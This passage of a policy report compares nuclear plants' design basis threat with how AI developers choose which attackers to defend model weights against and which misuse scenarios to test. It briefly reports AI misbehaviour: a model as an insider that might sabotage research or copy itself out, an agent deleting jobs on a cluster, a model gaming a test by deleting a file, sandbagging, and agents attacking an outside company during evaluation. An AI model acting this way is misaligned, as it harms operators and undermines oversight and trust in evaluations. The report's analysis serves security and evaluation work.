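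The NRC seems unsure how useful the change would be. It asked the public whether a new objective in § 73.55 would benefit future licensees, since § 73.100, a separate rule written for advanced reactors, already has a flexible one. The proposal would also let applicants using the older licensing rules choose § 73.100. If they did, the new wording in § 73.55 would mainly affect existing plants, for which "core damage" has a clear meaning.

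### Fewer fixed minimums

The current § 73.55 also sets requirements that apply whatever the profile contains. For example, a plant must have at least ten armed responders and must review its security programme every 24 months. The NRC would remove both figures, along with the requirements for minimum lighting and for clear zones beside fences. Each licensee would decide what it needed to defeat the DBT, and inspectors or licence reviewers would check the result.

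There is a good case for letting the profile decide. Modern cameras can see better in the dark than a guard can under the required 0.2 foot-candles of light, and no single number of responders suits every site. But a fixed minimum gives some protection when the profile is wrong. If a licensee calculated that six responders were enough to defeat the DBT, it could employ six instead of ten. The other four would have helped mostly against attackers stronger than the DBT, whom the calculation does not cover.

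The NRC would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in its security rules. The commissioners decided in October 2016 that the two phrases mean the same in practice, and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. If the phrases do mean the same, the new wording changes little, and the 2016 decision mattered more. The NRC gives no probability for either phrase, so neither can be used to decide whether a plant with a $P_E$ of 0.81 is good enough.

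### Relying on the police

Licensees could also rely partly on police or other armed responders from outside the site, or entirely on them with the commissioners' prior approval. They would need enough barriers to delay attackers until help arrived, and a plan for times when the police were unavailable. The NRC's training and qualification rules would not apply to the police, but licensees would have to give them information about the plant and offer them periodic training.

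This could be demanding. At the invented plant in the earlier timing calculation, attackers need 400 seconds to get from the fence to the end of their task. If police took 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) to arrive, they would be 800 seconds too late even if the alarm went off immediately at the fence. The licensee would have to add more than 13 minutes of delay after the first alarm. That may be practical for a small reactor in a vault, but much less so for a large existing plant with equipment spread over many buildings.

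In one respect, the proposal would improve on today's mock attacks, in which guards only simulate calling the police. A licensee that relied on the police would have to include them when it evaluated its defence, so there would finally be some direct evidence of how well they perform. The evidence would be useful only if the officers in the exercise resembled those who would be on duty during a real attack. The police also have other emergencies to deal with, and the NRC does not regulate them.

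Using the police would also weaken the case for limiting the profile to what private guards can face. Police have wider legal powers and may have heavier equipment, so the DBT for a plant that depends on them could reasonably include stronger attackers. But the proposal requires the police to deal with threats only up to the existing DBT.

### Comments and timetable

The public had until 27 July 2026 to comment, about a month after publication. NRC staff explained the proposal at an online public meeting in mid-July, according to Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026). The agency proposed eight rules with comment periods in July and August, as Judi Greenwald noted in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. Two of the draft guides for the security proposal, on physical protection programmes and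 contingency plans, were available only to affected licensees and people with clearance. The NRC said the public could comment in an informed way without them.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, filed a comment in support. In McGuire's summary of the comment, the flexible framework addresses the security of advanced reactors responsibly without unnecessarily limiting nuclear technology. The group recommended one change and answered the NRC's four questions. One was whether relaxations based on the record of existing plants, such as fewer drills, should also apply to new reactors, which have no such record. Lyman published his criticism in a blog post in September, after the comment period had closed.

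The executive order gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish its new rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC originally planned to publish the final security rule that day. By 1 September, the planned publication date had slipped to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Before publishing the rule, the NRC has to address the comments and send it to the White House's regulatory office for final review, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) explains in a separate fact sheet.

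On that timetable, the existing § 73.55 still applied in early December 2026. If the NRC publishes the final rule on 12 January 2027 and keeps the dates it proposed, the rule will take effect in February and licensees will have until July to comply.

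## Protecting AI model weights against specified attackers

AI developers in the United States have largely chosen for themselves which attackers to defend against, whereas a regulator specifies them for nuclear licensees. The asset developers most need to protect from theft is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model.

### What a thief gains

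The terms developers now use to describe attackers come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation. The study focused on weights because they are the product of everything that makes a model expensive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, because the developer doesn't see the thief's requests and so can't refuse or report them.

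When thieves take uranium, an inventory check will eventually show that it is missing. A developer whose weights have been copied still has the original, so it may not notice the theft, and it can't get the copy back. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly.

The large size of model weights helps defenders. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and that moving them secretly is difficult. If a model takes up two terabytes and the developer limits all traffic out of the building to one megabyte per second, copying the weights over the network would take two million seconds, or about 23 days. Like a thick wall at a nuclear plant, this limit delays the thief, which helps only if somebody detects the theft in time.

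### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. The categories describe single operations rather than the organisations behind them, so an intelligence service could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

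| Attack | People and time | Budget, up to | Examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2: can likely stop most such attempts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but more access | $1 million | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely stop syndicates or insiders |
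| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely stop most such operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with state resources | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations |

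The promise gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. SL4 covers only "most" OC4 operations, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 of those a year. As with drones, large numbers favour the attacker. If, for illustration, a system had a 95% chance of stopping each operation, independently of the others, it would have about a 40% chance of failing at least once against ten of them. A single failure would give the attacker a permanent copy of the weights.

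To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins and military takeover. It interviewed 32 experts and used their views to score how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence generally belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the method it counters. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, where much of the evidence is secret. RAND also assumed that states have methods nobody on its panel knew about, so the upper levels are based on an incomplete list.

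### A ladder compared with a single profile

Every NRC licensee has to meet the design basis threat, whereas nobody is required to reach any of RAND's security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their extension of RAND's levels descriptive rather than prescriptive. They estimate what an organisation would need if it wanted to stop a given attacker, and leave the choice of attacker to others.

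The ladder handles attackers outside the profile better than a DBT does. The operator of a nuclear plant that can defeat the attacker in its profile knows little about the next stronger one, because no official document has to describe it. A developer at SL3 can read a description of an OC4 operation and of what it would probably take to stop one. The definitions are also public, so outsiders can argue about which level a company should reach, which they can't do with the NRC's secret numbers.

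A single scale has a cost, though. RAND defined the categories so that each includes the capacities of all the lower ones, but real attackers don't line up so neatly. OC3 contains both a ten-person gang with no access to the company and a senior researcher with a great deal. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, while acknowledging that the defences only partly overlap. The NRC's profile gives the outside team an accomplice inside from the start. A gang that recruited a researcher would have both advantages, and a company that tested itself separately against each might miss the combination. (Bribery is on RAND's list of methods, so a careful user of the ladder would probably think of it.)

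Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that experts expect a system at that level to have. Like any prescribed list, these benchmarks have a weakness, because a company may have every measure in the SL3 benchmark without anyone having shown that the measures would keep out ten professionals.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, are also worth stealing, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five attackers to them. These insights can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so limits on network traffic hardly protect them. A company could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, but an attacker who couldn't steal the weights might then steal the insights.

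### The adversary in the SL5 standard

In March 2026, a non-profit task force completed a first draft of requirements for the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its main adversary almost unchanged from OC5, an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, using state infrastructure and access built up over decades. Security staff from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, contributed to the draft. In 2003, the nuclear industry's comments preceded cuts to the NRC's draft profile, but here the attacker's numbers stayed the same, perhaps because the standard is voluntary and nobody has to pay to meet it yet.

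Besides the weights, the draft covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, data going into the model that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could use to imitate it. It aims to protect the integrity and availability of all these as well as their secrecy. It therefore covers sabotage and theft in one profile, whereas the NRC has a separate DBT for each. RAND's 2024 study dealt only with theft.

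The profile also includes the AI models themselves. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as "a distinct form of insider threat", because it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Their released version has no measures specifically against this threat, though they expect defences against states to help considerably.

It makes sense to call a model an insider because it works inside the defences with access the company has given it, but the usual insider profile describes a person. The NRC's DBT assumed a single accomplice until 2007, while a company may run thousands of copies of one model, which could all share the same fault. The draft's human insiders go through interviews and reference checks, which have no obvious equivalents for a model.

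Motive is also difficult to establish. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, describes an incident in which an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster at Anthropic. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company had no monitoring record to check this against. A profile that includes models probably has to cover harmful accidents as well as attacks.

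The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft therefore focuses on slow work, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add protections. Similar reasoning can justify designing a new nuclear plant to withstand a stronger adversary.

### Whom Anthropic plans to stop

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving them. In its roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic still said that ASL-3 protections safeguard its most powerful models and that it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

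"Most attackers" is a weaker aim than it may sound, because criminal hackers far outnumber intelligence services. A company could be safe from most attackers and still be vulnerable to the few with the best resources. Anthropic had used the clearer phrase "non-state attackers" in a 2025 edition of the policy.

According to the blogger's summary of the August report, ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). The October 2024 version of the policy also put terrorist groups, ordinary employees and untargeted state hacking in scope, so the exclusion of states applies only to those that tailor an attack to the company.

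ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. SL3 includes insiders as senior as a member of the research leadership, whereas ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, roughly those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state (Anthropic 2026, version history). It released its first model under ASL-3 later that month.

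Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, mainly to get help with biological weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft was. It thought employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. It also considered the danger of AI systems sabotaging research from inside the company, but this generally didn't depend on anyone stealing weights.

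These reasons concern what a theft would lead to, so they are better than saying that insiders are hard to stop. But they show only that theft is the less likely route, and one employee who put the weights online would still create the large group of unsafeguarded users that Anthropic had in mind. The number of employees also changes, and in July 2026 Anthropic cited its growth as a reason to share some sensitive information with fewer staff.

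It has given two reasons for leaving out targeted state attacks. In 2024, it expected further testing to confirm that its models would add little to what such attackers could already do. By August 2026, according to the summary, it was saying that no leading developer, itself included, could meet the higher standard. The second reason could still hold after the first had failed, because a model may become valuable to a state without becoming easier to protect.

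Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises only protections that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more kinds of misuse. It says it can't commit to the stricter recommendation on its own because the overall risk also depends on competitors. For models that could automate AI research, the policy recommends SL4 along with protection against malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive.

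That recommendation also makes an unusual exception, under which developers don't have to treat actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime as threats to each other's weights. A profile that used this exception would depend partly on who had accepted the rules, whereas the NRC's test for enemy states now depends on what the attackers can do.

Weaker attackers still matter. In April 2026, according to the same summary, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. These included one that Anthropic had not generally released, which the contractors could reach for about two weeks. They didn't get the weights or any customer data, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Like the case of the protesters at Y-12, this is a reason to improve ordinary defences rather than to choose a stronger attacker profile.

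### Leaving states to the government

The NRC excludes enemy states under a public division of labour in which the armed forces are responsible for what the guards can't stop. When a company excludes states in its own policy, nobody else automatically becomes responsible for defending against them.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that the government must take over SL5 protection because only the government has the required authorities and capabilities, including facilities at secure locations with no connection to outside networks. Companies also have little reason to pay for this protection, since each extra layer costs much more than the last and society gets most of the benefit. Thiergart and colleagues are less certain, and leave open whether private vetting of staff could ever be good enough.

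Dividing responsibility for defense between companies and the state according to the attacker is harder for AI than for nuclear plants. Defending a plant against an army is obviously the state's job, but a foreign intelligence service may break into an AI company using the same stolen password as a criminal. IAPS recounts that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. The company may well have been right, but it had to make that judgment before the authorities had investigated.

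Patched software and protected passwords hinder spies as well as criminals, so defences against criminals should help more against a state's hackers than rifles would against an airliner. IAPS acknowledges that government help would not guarantee success, because foreign actors frequently break into high-security government systems.

Nuclear plants also have mitigation plans in case the guards fail, but weights have no equivalent. RAND thought it important to plan for the harm after a theft but left this out of its study, and nobody has a way to switch off a stolen copy. Leaving an attacker out of the profile is therefore riskier for weights than for nuclear plants, at least where the model could do serious harm.

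Timing adds to the problem, because Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027, at least a year before the task force's target for SL5. In *Previous goals*, the company accepts that it may become a target of the "world's best-resourced attackers". In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the physical security they would need.

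### Who would set and check the requirements

A regulator could decide which attacker developers should defend against. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for models in seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear facilities, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a regime needs an institution with authority and expertise, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Regimes that were weak in one of these four elements had more gaps in security. They also advised matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity, and involving the industry openly.

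Mitch and colleagues then sketched four options for AI.

| Option | Who sets the requirements | Who verifies them | How companies take part | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce, under a new law | Government, through audits, inspections and its own attempts to break in | All high-risk developers must register models and submit security plans | High |
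| Authorisation for federal use | Federal agencies, through purchasing rules | Independent assessors | Companies that want government business opt in | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium | Independent auditors and a consortium committee | Companies help write the requirements and join voluntarily | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Nobody, formally | Companies choose their own practices and may receive intelligence and technical help | Low |

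The government-enforced option most resembles the NRC's system, but it would include goals for protection against states, which the NRC does not require of its licensees. Mitch and colleagues expect it to provide the most security and to burden companies the most.

Under the industry option, the engineers who run the systems would write practical rules. But a consortium that needs volunteers has a reason to choose an attacker its members can already stop. The NRC faces similar pressure because it limits the threat to what a private guard force can reasonably face, even though companies can't opt out of its rules.

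None of the options determines how strong the attacker should be. The study recommends choosing a regime based on how dangerous people think AI will become, which is also the main disagreement about the attacker profile.

### Starting from the loss

Another approach identifies the losses to prevent before considering the attacker. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), presented at an MIT workshop in March, adapts STPA, a method from safety engineering. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, work out how the system could allow them, and set constraints that rule this out. Comer and Young contrast this "goals and losses first" strategy with "threat first" tactics, in which engineers take a design and add controls against particular attackers.

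They applied it to an AI data centre. They wrote down the steps the centre had to perform, cut every step and feature it could do without, defined how the remaining parts must behave, and repeated the process. This led to five decisions:

- The centre works intermittently and tolerates delays.
- It runs fixed software and has no networking.
- Its design is custom-made for one purpose.
- Only restricted physical inputs may enter.
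- Few people work on site.

A team that started with the threat might have kept the network and bought better tools to monitor it. Removing the network blocks remote theft over it, whether by a teenager or an intelligence service, including theft that would exploit software flaws nobody has discovered yet. The NRC's plans for large fires and explosions are similarly general, but they start after the damage, whereas Comer and Young try to prevent the loss.

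However, the stated challenge was still to secure the centre against loss from a specified attacker, a "nation-state threat actor", and that assumption presumably helped to justify such drastic cuts. The slides don't report a test of a finished building, but they do offer evidence that the method helped people to decide. By their account, executives reached an agreement in two days that might have taken two months. They also say that the method needs subject experts and, for a substantial departure from the standard process, a facilitator.

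If the attacker is specified, a developer can test its defences by hiring a team to try to break in. By RAND's definition of OC3, ten professionals working for several months would cost up to $1 million, which a company that spends hundreds of millions on training can afford. An OC4 test might cost $10 million, and the hired team would still lack a state's power to intercept communications. Only a few governments could stage an OC5 attack, so a company's claim to have reached SL5 would depend heavily on expert judgement.

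Once analysts specify a loss to prevent, inspectors can check the constraints directly, for example by tracing every cable to confirm that none leaves the building, or by trying to send data out faster than the limit allows. These checks don't require 1,000 hackers, and the results apply to more than one kind of attacker. But inspectors can't use them to decide how thick the walls should be or how many guards to hire, because that depends on who might come. The checks also miss any loss that the analysts left off the list. For example, a centre could keep its weights secret and still train a model on poisoned data.

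A data centre without networking also can't answer customers' questions within seconds. RAND assumed that commercial use requires models to be available online. On that assumption, a developer could train a model and use it for research in a building like Comer and Young's, but would have to run the copies that serve the public somewhere with a connection. The developer would still have to decide which attackers to protect those copies against.

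## Testing AI models against fixed misuse scenarios

Someone who wants to misuse a model rarely has to steal its weights, because most developers sell access to anyone with an account. Developers therefore test how much a model would help a malicious user before they release it. They start from a threat scenario, which specifies an actor, a route to harm and a target. They then try to estimate uplift, which is how much using the model increases the actor's chance of causing harm. The scenario gives testers a specific attacker, as the DBT does in a mock attack. The model passes if it doesn't help that attacker, whereas a plant has to stop the attack.

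### From a scenario to a score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out reasoning that developers had mostly left implicit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Theirs is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe to release because it can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. Their example concerns cyberattacks and works downwards from a scenario to a score:

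1. In the scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. The model must not make this person as effective as somebody in the next tier of skill, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
3. Testers choose proxy tasks that they can run safely and that should predict the real ability. Here these are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
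4. They set a threshold score that separates the two tiers, ideally after watching people of both kinds attempt the tasks with only internet search.
5. They run the model on the tasks, either by itself or with a person.

If the model stays below the threshold, the developer works through the list in reverse, arguing that the model can't do the tasks, so it can't lift the non-expert to the next tier, so this scenario poses no unacceptable risk. The developer repeats the process for other scenarios and concludes that the overall cyber risk is acceptable.

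Goemans and colleagues list ways in which each step could fail. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. They might also fail to get the model's best performance, particularly if a state has private data it could use to train a copy further. A model might even underperform deliberately, although in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of this.

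### Insiders who can already program

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts one step earlier, with the decision the test is meant to inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only with attacks in the coming year on infrastructure in one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the test doesn't need a nuclear scenario.

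The official then narrows the actor to developers who work for the infrastructure companies. These insiders can already program and know something about the network, so help with either would make little difference. They lack the skill to move from one computer to more important ones on the same network, which specialists call lateral movement. In the example, an AI system reaches the threshold if its code does this and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time.

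Each of these choices makes the test more precise but also narrower. The test omits research on the target because insiders don't need help with it, but an outsider would. A model that was excellent at such research and poor at lateral movement would pass. That result would correctly answer the official's question, but it would mislead anyone who later cited it as evidence that the model was safe for critical infrastructure in general.

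Gekker and colleagues also describe how scores can mislead even within the scenario. One AI system, asked to produce output identical to the contents of a file, deleted the file, returned nothing and got a nearly perfect score. Another had learned the answer to a security puzzle from its training data. Both faults make a model look more capable than it is. Testing a model without internet access can have the opposite effect, because real attackers are online.

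### An experiment with a fixed actor

Some developers measure uplift directly by giving people the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The actor had a little relevant education. For chemistry, participants needed at least one college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The researchers gave each participant a persona, a weapon type and a target, and asked for a plan that would cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned with the model. Two other groups used an ordinary search engine, and one of these came back on a second day to improve its plans with the model. Specialists graded each stage of every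 plan without knowing which group had written it.

Some of the model-assisted plans contained instructions that the specialists rated as highly as an expert's. But the study confirmed material uplift, meaning a significant improvement over public tools, only for radiological weapons. The comparison between people who started with and without the model is more reliable than the second-day comparison, which can't separate the model's help from the benefit of an extra day's work because no group revised its plans without the model.

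The study deliberately left out people with no relevant skills and people with medium or high skills. Its results are therefore evidence only about people between those two groups, and only about how well they plan, since nobody tried to carry out a plan.

### Anthropic's two weapons scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, uses two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, to cover more than one kind of actor.

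| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team |
| Route | Making or obtaining a known type of weapon and using it | Developing a new weapon and using it |
| Threshold | The model helps significantly | The model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Automated tests | Long virology tasks, virology questions with images, and designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Two tasks on predicting or designing how biological sequences behave |
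| Judgement on Mythos 5.1 | May meet the threshold, so Anthropic treats it as if it does | Does not meet it, with some uncertainty |

On the long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. On the virology questions it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On the screening test, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the results predict success in a laboratory. The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and applied the corresponding safeguards anyway.

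For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on specialists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. None of the experts has yet given a model a 4, the rating for help equal to a world-leading specialist's.

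A model below that threshold can still help attackers a great deal. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that the previous version, Mythos 5, did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Being below the threshold meant only that the model could not replace a rare specialist. Anthropic sensibly restricted access to some biology capabilities in both versions, although neither had crossed the threshold. But a reader who saw only the CB-2 result would have underestimated how much the model could help attackers.

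### When the easiest scenario covers the others

No developer can test every combination of actor, route and target. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" scenarios, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. If a model can't enable even those, they think other scenarios are unlikely to be a serious concern.

One failed test rules out many harder scenarios when each of them requires everything the tested scenario does and more. For example, a model that can't find a simple, well-known type of flaw in a short program is unlikely to find a subtle one in a long program, whoever is asking.

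How much a scenario requires of the model depends on how much of the work the user can do. A novice who wants to attack a power grid needs help with almost everything. A professional may need help with only one difficult part, so the professional's attack can be more sophisticated overall and still require less of the model. In that case, a model that fails the novice's scenario may still be able to help the professional.

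Skilled users may also get more out of the same answers. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 made errors such as giving quantities that were off by a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. A model that is too unreliable for a novice can still be useful to a specialist.

Testing only experts would not solve the problem either. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, with attackers ranging from amateurs to states, and found no uniform pattern in whether AI helped low-level or high-level attackers more. They based their figures on the judgement of human experts and of language models playing experts. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but the lack of a pattern is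 still a reason not to assume that AI consistently helps one group more.

### Five steps and two attackers

In an invented example, an attack has five steps, and the attacker must succeed at all of them. A novice has a 0.3 chance of success on each step. A specialist has the same chance on three of the steps but a 0.9 chance on the other two. An AI model raises both attackers' chances to 0.9 on those three steps and doesn't help with the other two.

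| Attacker | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | $0.3^5$ = 0.2% | $0.9^3 \times 0.3^2$ = 6.6% |
| Specialist | $0.9^2 \times 0.3^3$ = 2.2% | $0.9^5$ = 59% |

Suppose the developer will release the model if an attacker using it has less than a 10% chance of success. The model would pass a test on novices alone, even though a specialist using it would succeed more than half the time. The model raises the novice's chance of success by about 6 percentage points and the specialist's by about 57.

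The model multiplies both attackers' chances of success by 27, because it improves the same three steps for each. A study that reported only this multiple would show no difference between them. Which attacker matters more also depends on how many of each there are. The specialist's chance rises by nine times as much as the novice's, so if novices made nine times as many attempts, they would account for as many of the extra successes. Novices may well outnumber specialists by more than that, so it makes sense to test them, but the result can't replace a test on specialists.

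If the model instead helped only with the two steps the specialist had already mastered, the specialist would gain nothing and the novice would go from 0.2% to 2.2%. A test on novices would then cover both attackers. To tell which case applies, testers have to measure help with each step separately, as Gupta and colleagues did when they had specialists grade each stage of a plan.

The calculation treats the steps as independent. In practice, a novice may not notice that an early step has gone wrong and may carry the mistake into the next one, which would widen the gap between the two attackers.

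### Different routes and tools

Goemans and colleagues distinguish conventional cyberattacks from novel ones and propose tests only for the conventional ones, because nobody can list attacks that don't yet exist. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline in an emergency. They point out that harm could occur before anyone responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Monitoring also works badly for models that people can download and run themselves.

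An attacker's tools can matter as much as the route. A technically skilled attacker can build an agent, a program that lets a model search the web, run code and work through a long task. The attacker may be able to do more with this agent than by asking questions in a chat window, so Goemans and colleagues want developers to test agents separately. Some test suites don't cover them fully. *FUSE* (2026), a suite for measuring dangerous capabilities, excludes agents that act autonomously over long periods, attacks through tools, and the generation of anything other than text. It states these exclusions openly, which helps readers avoid applying a score too widely, but agents are now among the main ways people use AI.

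Users of a single model can also have different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A test of Fable with its safeguards on would not show what a malicious employee of an approved laboratory could do with Mythos.

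These scenarios also assume that a person decides to cause harm, but in July 2026, AI agents attacked an outside company while being evaluated. Anthropic assesses misaligned behaviour by its models under a separate scenario. In its September system card, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk this behaviour poses from "very low" to "low", because it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

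### From one attempt to the total risk

Even a perfect measurement of one attacker's chance of success would not show whether the total risk is acceptable. Murray and colleagues calculate risk from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. AI can increase all four, and none of them dominated across the nine kinds of attack. Proxy tasks mainly concern the chance that an attempt succeeds.

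Speed alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If the model also let the novice in the five-step example try ten times instead of once, the chance of at least one success would rise from 6.6% to 49%, even though each attempt would be no more likely to succeed. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template doesn't cover larger or more frequent attacks, and recommend research on them.

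Risks also add up across scenarios. If each of 20 independent scenarios had a 1% chance of leading to a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 18%. The template assumes that individually acceptable risks are also acceptable together, and a developer would have to justify that assumption separately.

Murray and colleagues argue that developers should estimate the risk itself, because a developer that only checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk. Goemans and colleagues stated their threshold in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. The estimates by Murray and colleagues are very uncertain, which suggests this caution was justified. But breaking the risk into factors is useful even without good numbers, because it shows which factors a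 test leaves out.

Some developers promise to look beyond the scenarios they test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that promises to make a compelling case that no threat model it has left out "represents a substantial amount of risk". The assessment gave the framework only 25% for defining its method precisely, partly because the developer did not explain how it would justify its choice of threat models. The same problem arises with the unmeasured share of attempts at a nuclear plant, and running the existing tests more often would not solve it.

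### AI-assisted attacks on nuclear plants

To test whether a model would help someone attack a nuclear plant, developers need a description of the attacker. Regulators already have one in the DBT. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops with nuclear security experts. Lackner and Kara (2025) set out the results for the Vienna centre that December in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) followed in January, but neither document mentions the DBT.

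Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three stages, which are choosing a target, planning and building skills, and carrying out the attack. The experts expected AI to help mostly with the first two. A model could combine licence applications, environmental reviews and satellite images to work out a plant's layout, fill in redacted passages, or identify a weakly protected site. Some experts noted that older software could also sift through large amounts of data. According to both documents, AI will probably do more to make familiar kinds of attack easier than to create new ones.

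If they are right, AI may change how many people fit the profile more than it changes the profile. The NRC's sabotage DBT already assumes attackers who know which equipment to destroy and who may have help from an insider. A plant that can defeat them should also be able to handle attackers who learned the same things from an AI model. But a group that previously lacked this knowledge could now reach the level of the DBT. The public description of the attacker doesn't specify how often attacks will be attempted, so the danger would increase without any change to that description.

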